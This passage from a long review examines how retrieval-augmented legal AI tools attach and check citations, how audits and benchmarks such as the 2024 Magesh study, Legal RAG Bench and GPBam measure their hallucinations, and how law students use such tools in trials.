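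A second model can also check the first one's choice. Demir paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with pplx-decider, a cheap "decision model" that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The system accepted an answer only when both models chose the same option, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, and the share of correct answers barely changed. However, unnecessary reviews, in which a person had to check an item even though the right holding was among the options, rose from 3.0% to 12.7% of questions. Free-text answers would be harder to check this way because the models would have no fixed options to agree on.

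Developers can also train models directly to abstain. *Sufficient Context* replaced some training answers with "I don't know", but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) develops models that score legal answers, using pairs of answers in which one reports insufficient evidence and the other states that the accused received five years in prison. It scores correctness separately from faithfulness to the passages.

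Many legal questions need a partial answer. For example, a tenant may ask whether her landlord must return her deposit and how soon, when the retrieved law settles only the first point. If the adviser abstains completely, it withholds useful information, but to answer both parts it has to invent a deadline. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* notes that most tests of abstention give one score per question, so they can't show whether a system answers the part the law supports and abstains on the rest.

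### Attaching the citations

Systems add citations in two main ways. In the first, the system numbers the passages and the generator writes a number after each statement. The generator predicts that number like any other text, so it can choose the wrong one. In the second, the generator writes the answer first, and another step looks for a source for each statement. That step may find a document on the same subject that played no part in producing the statement and may not support it.

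Some of Westlaw's answers stated rules from overruled cases without citing them. The second method would explain this if Magesh and colleagues are right that the tool suppressed citations to red-flagged cases after writing the answer. Thomson Reuters has not published enough detail to confirm this. A system that adds citations afterwards could instead delete or rewrite a sentence whose source is missing or flagged.

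A related error attributes a claim to a more authoritative source than the one it came from. The same tool gave the researchers an answer citing a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure as making certain filing deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court cannot excuse a late filing even if the other side doesn't object. The rule contains no such paragraph. The claim is probably also wrong, because the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) that deadlines under a related provision were not jurisdictional.

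The researchers also infer that the invented paragraph came from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision among the search results. If so, the generator presented one court's outdated view as the text of a federal rule.

Adding more citations doesn't solve the problem. In the DeepKnown comparison, Google's hosted service gave seven wrong answers that included citations. They cited 13 documents on average, and the one about housing targets cited 35. Someone at a public-service counter couldn't check that many while a client waited.

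### Checking quotations and claims

Exact quotation is the easiest safeguard to automate. The generator copies the words it relies on, and a simple program searches for them in the cited document. This check would have exposed the invented paragraph in Rule 4007. The quotation also gives the user a specific sentence to read instead of a whole judgment.

A genuine quotation can still mislead. Westlaw's answer about *Bragg v. Linden Research* could have quoted the decision word for word while presenting the defendant's promise as the court's ruling. A quotation can also stop just before a sentence that qualifies or contradicts it.

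Claim-level checking goes further by splitting the answer into short factual statements and asking a language model whether the retrieved text supports each one, contradicts it or does neither. Das and colleagues tested one such program, RefChecker, running on GPT-4-0613, a 2023 model. They used 838 claims, labelled by a legal expert, from answers about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Luxembourg civil code. In the table, "found" is the share of the expert's labels that the program reproduced, and "reliable" is the share of the program's labels that were right.

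| Expert's label | GDPR claims | Found | Reliable | Civil code claims | Found | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 295 | 73% | 85% | 284 | 82% | 89% |
| Neither | 151 | 72% | 68% | 77 | 62% | 53% |
| Contradicted | 7 | 14% | 3% | 24 | 33% | 24% |

The program was fairly good at recognising supported claims, but 11% to 15% of the claims it labelled as supported were not. It was far worse at recognising contradictions. The percentages imply that it caught 9 of the 31 contradictions and raised about 60 false alarms. Contradictions matter most in legal advice because they include answers that tell a user the opposite of what the law provides. With so few contradictions in the test, these rates are very uncertain, and a newer model would probably do better.

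Splitting answers into claims seems to work better, although the paper's figures conflict. It reports that at least 98% of the extracted claims were valid, but gives 86.6% in its description of the dataset. Neither figure measures how many claims the program missed, and missed claims go unchecked. One expert labelled all the claims, so the researchers couldn't measure how often lawyers would disagree.

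Even a perfect checker of this kind would measure only whether the retrieved passages support the answer. It might pass the claim that bankruptcy deadlines are jurisdictional, because the 1996 decision apparently supports it. It also wouldn't detect a missing exception if every sentence in the answer had support.

### Questions that assume something false

Some questions contain a legal mistake, such as asking how to claim a right that doesn't exist. A system that accepts the premise may find a real source that seems to support it. Magesh and colleagues included 22 such questions in their test. One asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

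The tools handled questions containing a false premise better than any other category. When asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process, Lexis+ AI explained that intentional interference can violate it but negligence can't, and cited cases for both points. Agreement with a user's mistake contributed to 6% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 3% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and none from Westlaw's tool. Ask Practical Law AI did well partly by refusing to answer most of these questions. When it answered one that wrongly assumed Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, it accepted the mistake and added more false information about the case.

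GPT-4 also corrected many false premises without any retrieved text, so retrieval may not be the reason systems correct them. The premises in the test were fairly clear-cut. An ordinary user is more likely to be slightly wrong, for instance by assuming that a notice period runs from the date on a letter when it runs from delivery. A system could treat such assumptions as claims and check them against the retrieved law before it answers. To do that, it would have to recognise when a source contradicts a claim, which RefChecker did very poorly.

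## How accurate complete systems are, and how much retrieval contributes

Separate scores for search and generation don't show how often a user gets a sound answer, because the generator can misread the results of a successful search or answer correctly from memory when the search fails. Measuring that requires putting questions to a complete system and checking its answers.

### The 2024 audit of legal research tools

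Magesh and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of this kind on commercial legal research tools. They registered 202 questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before running them, so that they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones failed. The set had four parts:

- 80 general research questions, including 20 from bar exam practice material
- 70 questions that depended on place or date, such as points on which US appeals courts disagree
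- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 questions that contained a false premise

They put these to Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo answered the same questions closed-book.

The researchers scored every answer by hand as accurate (correct and grounded), incomplete (a refusal, or correct but ungrounded) or hallucinated (incorrect or misgrounded). To check that the categories were clear, a fourth scorer, who hadn't discussed the answers with the others, rescored 48 of them and agreed on 41. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

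κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.77, which is good for a task like this and implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of the answers. But two careful scorers still disagreed on one answer in seven, so a difference of a few points between tools means little.

The last column of the table shows hallucinated answers as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers combined. The paper's figures vary by a point from place to place.

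| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it kept its rate down by leaving most questions without a complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations. A comparison of advisers therefore needs both the hallucination rate and the share of questions answered completely.

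GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, so the retrieval systems were better overall. But when the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. That result is striking for Westlaw's tool, which appears to have been built on GPT-4. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because it was instructed not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" and so probably guessed more often.

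Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A longer answer has more room for a mistake. If Westlaw's tool had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, its hallucination rate would have been 1 − 0.83^(350/219), or about 26%. Length could therefore account for roughly half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

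To find the causes, the researchers compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. The next table shows the percentage of each tool's hallucinated answers to which each cause contributed, with the equivalent number of answers per 100 questions in brackets. An answer could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
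| Poor retrieval | 47% (8) | 20% (7) | 34% (6) |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% (6) | 23% (8) | 34% (6) |
| Reasoning error | 28% (5) | 61% (20) | 49% (9) |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% (1) | 0% (0) | 3% (under 1) |

Per 100 questions, poor retrieval led to a hallucination about equally often in all three tools, although the percentages make it look like a problem mainly for Lexis+ AI. Reasoning errors account for almost the whole gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, so better search would have done little to close it. These are judgements about likely causes, because the researchers couldn't see exactly what text reached each model. The table also leaves out failed searches that ended in a refusal.

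The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions to test vendors' claims that retrieval had solved the hallucination problem. It clearly hadn't, but because the questions were difficult, the rates don't estimate how often a lawyer's everyday questions get wrong answers.

### The vendors' objections and the second test

The first version of the audit, released in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's own guides and articles.

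Critics said this compared unlike products. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, asked the Westlaw tool the question about Justice Ginsburg that Ask Practical Law AI had got wrong, and it correctly answered that she had not dissented. Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching primary law. It then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and they ran their questions on it between 23 and 27 May.

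The objection was partly right, because the first test had understated what Thomson Reuters could offer. The Westlaw tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also nearly twice as many hallucinated ones.

LexisNexis objected to the definition. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination" and that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate. The definition does cover more than invented cases, but it seems the right one for judging advice, because a wrong answer is just as bad for a tenant when the case it cites is real.

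Pfeifer also said that an upgrade in late April 2024, after the test, had addressed many of the problems. The researchers agree that their results don't cover the upgraded version. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) adds that the audit covers neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, which it dates to August 2025. It also quotes another blog's complaint that the vendors answered the audit by citing unpublished internal data.

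The same article gives evidence that the newer tools still make mistakes. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, although all the authorities it cited were real. One brief can't show how often this happens, but the audit found the same kind of misgrounded error in the older products.

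The audit would be fairly easy to repeat. Magesh and colleagues kept a random half of their questions private so that later models couldn't train on them, although the vendors have already received them all once through their search boxes.

### Later tests of products

In October 2025, the company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, a test of legal research that put 200 questions about US law to three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and a group of lawyers. Accuracy made up half of the overall score and required a substantively correct answer with no errors.

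All four AI products outperformed the lawyers and scored within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). With 200 questions, differences that small between the products could easily be due to chance. Decoder.ca's *Alexi Validated as Legal AI Leader in Global Report* (2025), a short item that reads like a company announcement, gives Alexi's accuracy as 80% and the lawyers' as 71%. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that the products struggled with questions covering several jurisdictions.

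ChatGPT can search the web, so it may have used retrieval too. Its strong result in this test therefore doesn't show that a curated legal database adds little.

A bigger weakness is which vendors took part. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that all the market leaders were missing. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one large vendor was tested but then refused to let its scores be published. If vendors can withdraw once a test is under way, the published scores will tend to come from the products that did well.

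The 2026 test by Afane and colleagues did include both market leaders, but only their tools for comparing the laws of many states. On the unemployment insurance questions, Lexis+ AI scored 64% and Westlaw's tool scored 58%, both below the 70% that a standard RAG system had reached in earlier work. The companies' size and large databases therefore did not guarantee better answers than researchers could get from an ordinary set-up. The commercial tools' true scores are probably somewhat higher, because the answer key contained errors.

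These product tests cannot show how much retrieval contributes, because the products also differ in their models, instructions and databases. Measuring that contribution requires an experiment that changes one part at a time.

### A test in which the retriever mattered most

Butler and Butler ran such an experiment in *Legal RAG Bench*. Their corpus is the Criminal Charge Book, a reference work for judges in the Australian state of Victoria, which they divided into 4,876 passages. They picked passages at random and wrote 100 difficult questions, each designed as far as possible to require one passage to answer. They also avoided the passage's own wording, so that keyword matching would help little.

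They then tested every combination of three embedding models and two generators, keeping the rest of the system unchanged. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer was correct and whether the retrieved passages supported it. The second measure is what computer scientists call groundedness.

There were 100 questions, so each figure below is both a percentage and a number of questions. The last column is a minimum calculated from the other columns.

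| Generator | Embedding model | Labelled passage found | Grounded | Correct | Correct without the labelled passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kanon 2 Embedder | 86 | 95 | 95 | at least 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52 | 96 | 77 | at least 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Embedding 001 | 53 | 92 | 75 | at least 22 |
| GPT-5.2 | Kanon 2 Embedder | 86 | 97 | 93 | at least 7 |
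| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52 | 87 | 76 | at least 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini Embedding 001 | 53 | 82 | 73 | at least 20 |

Changing the embedding model from OpenAI's to Kanon 2 raised the average number of correct answers from 76.5 to 94. Changing the generator shifted the average by only 1.6, which could easily be chance. Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval sets the upper limit on the performance of many legal RAG systems.

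The second row shows that finding the labelled passage mattered less than this suggests. OpenAI's embedding model found the passage for 52 questions, yet Gemini answered 77 correctly, so it answered at least 25 correctly without the passage.

It could have answered those 25 from memory or from other passages. The groundedness score suggests it used other passages. Only 4 of the 100 answers in that row lacked support in the retrieved text, so at least 21 of the 25 were correct and supported by another passage. A reference book often states a rule in several places, so a test that labels only one of them will underrate the search.

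Butler and Butler also sort the errors into three types, checked in this order:

1. A hallucination is an answer that the retrieved passages don't support, even if it is correct.
2. A retrieval error is a supported but incorrect answer given when the labelled passage was missing.
3. A reasoning error is a supported but incorrect answer given when the labelled passage was present.

By this definition, Gemini 3.1 Pro hallucinated in 5.7% of answers and GPT-5.2 in 11.3%. These figures can't be compared with the 17% to 33% in the 2024 audit, because Magesh and colleagues defined hallucination differently. They would count a faithful summary of a law that didn't apply, but not a true answer that lacked a citation.

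The order of the checks also affects the results, because when a search fails and the model invents an answer, the error counts as a hallucination even though better retrieval might have prevented it. This seems to have happened with GPT-5.2, whose answers lacked support 3% of the time with Kanon 2, but 13% and 18% of the time with the two weaker embedding models. Gemini's figures barely changed, so the choice of generator can matter most when the search has failed.

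Butler and Butler disclose that they founded Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2 and paid for the benchmark. They also published the data and code, so others can check the result. In tests on Canadian case law by Zhao and colleagues, Kanon 2 did slightly worse than its rivals. Its best set-up found 41% of the labelled documents in the first ten results, compared with 46% for Gemini Embedding 2. Gemini Embedding 2 is newer than the Google model in *Legal RAG Bench*, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that Kanon 2's large lead may not carry over to other collections.

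### A test in which better retrieval added little

Al Zubaer and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with GPBam, their set of 81 German exam cases. Each case gives about 900 words of facts, and the model has to write a complete legal opinion. The reference solutions average about 7,000 words. Three open-weight models compare each opinion with the reference solution and mark it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The score is the median of the three marks, multiplied by 100.

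The researchers first had 32 models write the opinions without retrieval. Seven of them then did so again with each of eight search setups and in an oracle condition that supplied the text of the provisions cited in the reference solution. The oracle covered 91% of those provisions because the corpus lacked the rest.

In the table, "best search" is the highest score a model reached with any of the eight set-ups, so it slightly overstates how well search works.

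| Generator | No retrieval | Best search | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.8 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.9 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 30.6 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 30.6 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.8 | 32.4 | 35.6 |
| Magistral Small | 23.3 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 25.2 |

With a fixed number of results, the best search set-up found nearly three times as many of the cited provisions as the worst. But no set-up added more than 4.1 points, and three of the seven models didn't improve significantly with any of them. The oracle, which supplied the right law, improved every model by between 2 and 6 points, but that wasn't enough to make a weak opinion good.

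Further experiments with three of the models show where the gain came from. When the researchers listed the right provisions without their text, the scores hardly changed, so the models needed the wording itself. When the researchers supplied only the ten most-cited provisions, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b kept over 90% of their gain and DeepSeek kept about two-thirds. A search that reliably found the ten most important provisions might therefore do nearly as well as one that found all 52.

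The models also made poor use of what they received. DeepSeek was given almost all of the cited provisions but cited 41% of them in its opinions, and no other model cited a larger share.

### Why the two results differ

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | *Legal RAG Bench* | GPBam |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 4,876 passages from one reference book | 113,362 federal and Bavarian provisions |
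| Needed for an answer | One labelled passage | About 52 provisions |
| Share found | 52% to 86% | 3.5% to 24% |
| Generators tested with retrieval | 2 strong proprietary models | 7 open-weight models |
| Answers without retrieval | Not tested | Tested |
| Scoring | Correct or incorrect | 0 to 100 |

Poor search can't be the main explanation for GPBam's small gains, because the oracle supplied nearly all of the 52 provisions and still added only a few points. The actual searches found far fewer. In the set-ups that returned ten passages, tripling recall raised the number of provisions found from about 2 to about 5, too few to expect a large improvement.

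Corpus size fails as an explanation for the same reason. Finding a provision among 113,362 is harder than finding a passage among 4,876, but the oracle removes that difficulty. A larger corpus can also be necessary, since about 39% of the provisions cited in the solutions are state law, which a federal collection does not contain. When the researchers added Bavarian law, recall rose from 2.3% to 3.5%, while the scores of the five models tested with and without it changed by between −0.8 and +1.8 points.

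The kind of text probably matters more. A reference book for judges explains how the law works, so one passage can contain most of an answer, whereas a statute gives the rule and leaves the reader to work out how it applies. Al Zubaer and colleagues found that doctrinal terms of the kind their cases raise appear in 0.39% of statute passages but in 38.5% of court decisions. However, supplying headnotes, which are short summaries of court decisions, didn't significantly improve the opinions. That result counts against this explanation, although ten headnotes of about 40 words each contain much less material than a chapter of a reference book.

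How much retrieval adds seems to depend heavily on what the model learned in training. Without retrieval, DeepSeek cited 26% of the provisions in the reference solutions. The best search found 24%, using up to 50 passages. Retrieval adds little when the model can already cite as much of the relevant law as the search returns. One of the better search methods also relied on what a model had learned. A language model predicted which provisions would apply, and the program looked them up. With ten passages, this method found 9% of the cited provisions, compared with 3.5% for an ordinary combination of keyword and embedding search, though it did worse on state law.

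Al Zubaer and colleagues also asked all 32 models to recite 100 important provisions from memory. Models that recited better tended to write better opinions, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. A stronger model is likely to be better at both tasks, so this doesn't prove that knowing the text produces better opinions. The correlation was still 0.75 after the researchers controlled for a general measure of ability.

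*Legal RAG Bench* has no closed-book test, so it doesn't show how much its generators already knew or how much retrieval adds in total. It does show that a good embedding model is better than a mediocre one. The German test with dated questions gives better evidence of retrieval's contribution because it includes amendments too recent for the models to have learned. On those, dated retrieval raised ChatGPT-5.1's share of correct outcomes from 40% to 83%. Retrieval seems to help most when the model can't know the answer and a small amount of text is enough to supply it.

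Scoring widens the difference further. In *Legal RAG Bench*, one missing passage can turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. In GPBam, the judges also mark structure, completeness and the application of rules to facts, so a missing provision lowers only part of the score. Each mark moves in steps of 10 points, so an average gain of 4 points would result if four opinions in ten rose by one step. That gain measures something different from a gain of 17 correct answers in 100.

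Each conclusion depends on which models the researchers compared. Butler and Butler tested two generators of similar strength and three embedding models, of which Kanon 2 was far ahead. The other two embedding models differed by only 2.5 correct answers in 100, so the finding that retrieval dominates depends entirely on Kanon 2. The choice of generator would have mattered more if they had included a weak one. In GPBam, the seven models' scores ranged from 22 to 44 points without retrieval, a much wider gap than any search could close.

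*Legal RAG Bench* seems more relevant to an adviser that answers the public's questions. Someone who asks about a deposit usually needs one rule and perhaps an exception, and a failed search can easily reverse the answer. GPBam is more relevant to a system that drafts full opinions, where spending on a stronger generator would probably help more than spending on search.

Even on short questions, though, better search doesn't always give better answers. Al Zubaer and colleagues point out that in the US bar exam and housing tests, adding the legal issue to the query helped the search find more of the right passages but didn't consistently increase the number of correct answers.

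### Giving a model the right cases

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar oracle comparison with Canadian case law. In one condition the generator received ordinary search results, and in the other the system searched only the documents that human annotators had used for the reference answer. A language model split each answer into individual claims. Accuracy is the share of those claims that the reference answer supports, and groundedness is the share that the supplied documents support.

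| Generator | Accuracy, ordinary search | Accuracy, oracle | Groundedness, ordinary search | Groundedness, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 58% | 77% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 49% | 63% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 42% | 58% | 71% | 75% |

Giving the models the right documents raised accuracy by 14 to 16 points, much more than in GPBam. Groundedness, or how faithfully the models used their sources, rose by only 2 to 5 points, and the judge still rated about a fifth to a quarter of the claims as unsupported.

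Some of the gain in accuracy is probably due to the scoring. The annotators wrote each reference answer from particular cases, so a generator that receives those cases will tend to make the same points. A sound answer based on other relevant cases would score lower. The measure also counts a true statement as an error if the reference answer doesn't contain it, and it doesn't penalise omissions. This favours short answers, which may explain why Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, came first. Its answers averaged about 6,000 characters, compared with 11,600 for Gemini and 14,700 for Qwen.

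### How far to trust a model's grading

Except for the 2024 audit, the experiments that separate retrieval from writing all use language models as judges. Magesh and colleagues decided against this in their audit, arguing that the language models of the time couldn't reliably tell a court's holding from its side remarks. They also noted that the evidence of an error often lies outside the cited document, as when a later case has overruled it. Newer models are much better readers, but a judge that sees only the answer and its sources still lacks that outside evidence.

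A model seems to judge more reliably when its task is simpler. In *Legal RAG Bench*, GPT-5.2 made yes/no decisions by comparing each answer with a reference answer. Butler and Butler report that an internal review found it 99% accurate, though they don't say how many decisions they checked. GPT-5.2 also judged its own answers, but it gave Gemini's slightly higher marks on average, so there is no sign that it favoured itself much. A small bias couldn't produce Kanon 2's lead of 17 or more points.

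Zhao and colleagues gave their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harder task of deciding whether long judgments support a claim. When two other models repeated the task, their decisions correlated with Gemini's at 0.68 and 0.73, where 1 would be complete agreement. About half of the claims marked unsupported that the researchers checked by hand were false alarms. Allowing for this, they estimated that between 8% and 29% of claims were hallucinated. That range is too wide for an operator to judge whether a system is safe to use, but the judge can still be used to detect a large difference between two systems.

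GPBam's three judge models had the hardest task, and Al Zubaer and colleagues tested them most thoroughly. The judges gave every reference solution 100 points, and gave 0 to a well-written solution to the wrong case. They ranked the 32 models in nearly the same order (correlations of 0.95 to 0.99), but agreed less on the scores of individual opinions (0.78 to 0.81). Some were stricter than others, with average marks of 25, 28 and 33. Each scored its own opinions slightly too high, and correcting for this lowered the three models' scores by 1.6 to 2.7 points.

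No human examiner has marked the GPBam opinions. As a partial check, Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, marked 21 of them. It ranked them in a similar order to the three judges but marked the better ones more harshly. According to its written comments, the main disagreement was about invented provisions and reversed conclusions, which the judges seemed to penalise too lightly. Retrieval is supposed to prevent errors such as invented provisions, so if the judges overlook them, GPBam's central finding may understate the benefit of supplying the law.

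Human marking wouldn't be a perfect standard either. Al Zubaer and colleagues cite research in which several examiners marked the same German law exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average.

### Older results and current models

Every system in these tests is older than the strongest models available in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap is largest for the 2024 audit, which tested GPT-4-era products, so its percentages shouldn't be used to describe any current tool. The kinds of error it found are still worth testing for, because Zhao and colleagues found several of them in models from 2025 and 2026. *Legal RAG Bench* used leading models from early 2026, so its results are much closer to current practice.

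GPBam gives the best indication of how much difference a newer generator can make. Without retrieval, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67.1. The best of the seven models tested with retrieval reached 47.9, even when it had the right statutes. Claude Opus 5 ran through an agent program that added its own instructions, which may explain part of its 28-point lead over that model but is unlikely to explain all of it.

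For cost reasons, the researchers didn't test either of these two models with retrieval. Their greater built-in knowledge wouldn't necessarily make them gain less from it. DeepSeek, the strongest of the seven weaker models, gained more from the oracle than the two weakest did. A stronger model may also make better use of the retrieved text.

Even the strongest models do not know the law well enough to quote it without a source. When Claude Opus 5 recited the 100 provisions most often cited in the GPBam solutions, it scored 75 out of 100 for overlap with the official wording. For the 100 provisions that German courts cite most, it scored 90. Some of the mismatch may be harmless abridgement, but a missing "not" or a changed deadline would barely lower such a score.

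## How people check and rely on the advice

The last safeguard in most of these systems is the reader, who may be a lawyer with a database subscription or a tenant with a phone. A program can look up a citation or search for a quotation, but the reader still has to judge whether the source supports the answer and governs the case.

### What it takes to check one citation

Checking a single cited claim takes at least four steps:

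1. Open the source and confirm that it is the document the answer names.
2. Find the relevant passage and read enough around it to see whether the court is stating its own view or a party's.
3. Confirm that the source applied on the as-of date, that no later decision has overruled it, and that it comes from a body with authority over the question.
4. Compare the source with the claim, including any conditions and exceptions.

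The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows how far a bad citation can get through these steps. John Farris pleaded guilty but appealed an increase in his sentencing level for leading others in drug trafficking. His lawyer's brief, which began as a draft from Westlaw's AI platform CoCounsel, relied on two of the court's earlier decisions.

| Check | *United States v. Washington* | *United States v. Anthony* |
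|---|---|---|
| Does the decision exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it contain the words the brief quotes? | No | No |
| Did the court set the increase aside, as the brief states? | No, it upheld the increase | Yes |
| Did it do so for the reason the brief gives? | Does not arise | No, the ground was a counting method that had nothing to do with Farris's appeal |

Both of these cases pass the first check, which exposes an invented case within a minute or so. A search for the quoted words would have caught both errors, but only because the brief put its false statements in quotation marks. If it had paraphrased, someone would have had to read *Washington* to learn that the court had ruled the other way. The error about *Anthony* is even harder to catch, because the brief described the outcome correctly and got only the reason wrong. It quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant had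 supervised anyone, when the defendant had conceded that he was a supervisor.

Longer answers also take longer to check. Suppose one claim in every 35 words needs checking and each check takes ten minutes. An answer of 350 words, the average for Westlaw's tool in the 2024 audit by Magesh and colleagues, would then take 100 minutes to verify. Ask Practical Law AI's answers were half as long, so they would take 50 minutes. Spot checks are quicker but unreliable. If one of the ten claims in a 350-word answer is wrong, checking three at random will find the error only 30% of the time.

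Magesh and colleagues argue that lawyers must either check every claim by hand and lose much of the time the tool was meant to save, or skip some checks and neglect their professional duties. The choice is probably a little less stark, because a lawyer who researches without AI also has to read the cases before citing them. A good tool can still save the time spent finding cases, though not the time spent reading them.

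### Trials with law students

A tool's error rate alone doesn't show how many errors end up in its users' work, since users may catch its mistakes or add their own. In a randomised trial, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026, *AI-Powered Lawyering*) compared work done with Vincent AI, a retrieval-based legal tool from vLex, with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and without AI. Both companies gave participants free access but did not fund the study.

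The participants were 127 law students from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota. Each completed six tasks, such as writing a client email, drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), every student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, arranged at random. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that the students received training in the tools beforehand.

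LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) gives these results from the first version of the paper, compared with working without AI:

| Measure | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, on four of the six tasks | 8% to 15% | about 10% to 28% |
| Reduction in time, on five of the six tasks | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Hallucinations in the completed work | 3 | 11 |

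Students using Vincent AI produced roughly as many hallucinations as students without AI, according to the abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering*. This is encouraging for retrieval, but the numbers are small. If Vincent AI and o1-preview were equally likely to lead to a hallucination, and each hallucination occurred independently, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would still come up about 6% of the time. The tools also differed in more than retrieval, because Vincent AI supplies ready-made prompts and o1-preview plans its answer before writing.

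The hallucination counts come from the students' finished work, which they had a chance to correct. Vincent AI may have made fewer errors, or its links to sources may have helped students catch more of them. An operator would want to know which, because only making fewer errors would protect a user who never opens the links.

The quality gains were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. o1-preview, unlike Vincent AI, also deepened the legal analysis in three of the six tasks. Evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview helped when students had to focus on a single supplied document. This should worry reviewers, because a clear and well-organised memo is more convincing whether or not its law is right.

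The time savings already account for any checking the students chose to do. On a task that takes two hours without AI, a saving of 14% to 37% is about 17 to 44 minutes. If each check takes ten minutes, verifying two to five more claims would use up that time. Fully verifying a long answer on an unfamiliar subject could easily take longer than the time the tool saves.

These results were still better than those of an earlier trial of GPT-4 without legal retrieval. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

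A different worry is that people who let AI do the reading won't understand the law well enough to notice mistakes. A trial that Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz published in April 2026 bears on this. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft, describes its design. About 100 law students worked through four tasks on an obscure area of property law:

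1. They had up to 75 minutes to write a memo setting out a legal rule from five supplied sources. Half used Gemini 2.5 Pro and half used no AI.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions without the sources or AI.
3. They applied the rule to new facts in a second memo, again without AI.
4. Both groups had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

The students who had used AI in the first task wrote better memos in less time. They also did better than the others on the third task, when nobody had AI. The researchers had expected the opposite, but they found no sign that early use had reduced the students' understanding. The hurried revision at the end made many memos slightly worse, and the researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or short of time.

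The trial resembles an oracle condition, since every student received the right sources. It suggests that AI can help people understand a small set of well-chosen texts. It doesn't test whether the students would notice that a sixth source was missing or that one of the five no longer applied. Neither trial planted false citations to measure how many the students would catch. All the participants were law students, who presumably check sources more readily and competently than the general public. The 2026 paper also warns that skills could decline over years of use, which an experiment lasting a few hours can't detect.

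### Filings that nobody had checked properly

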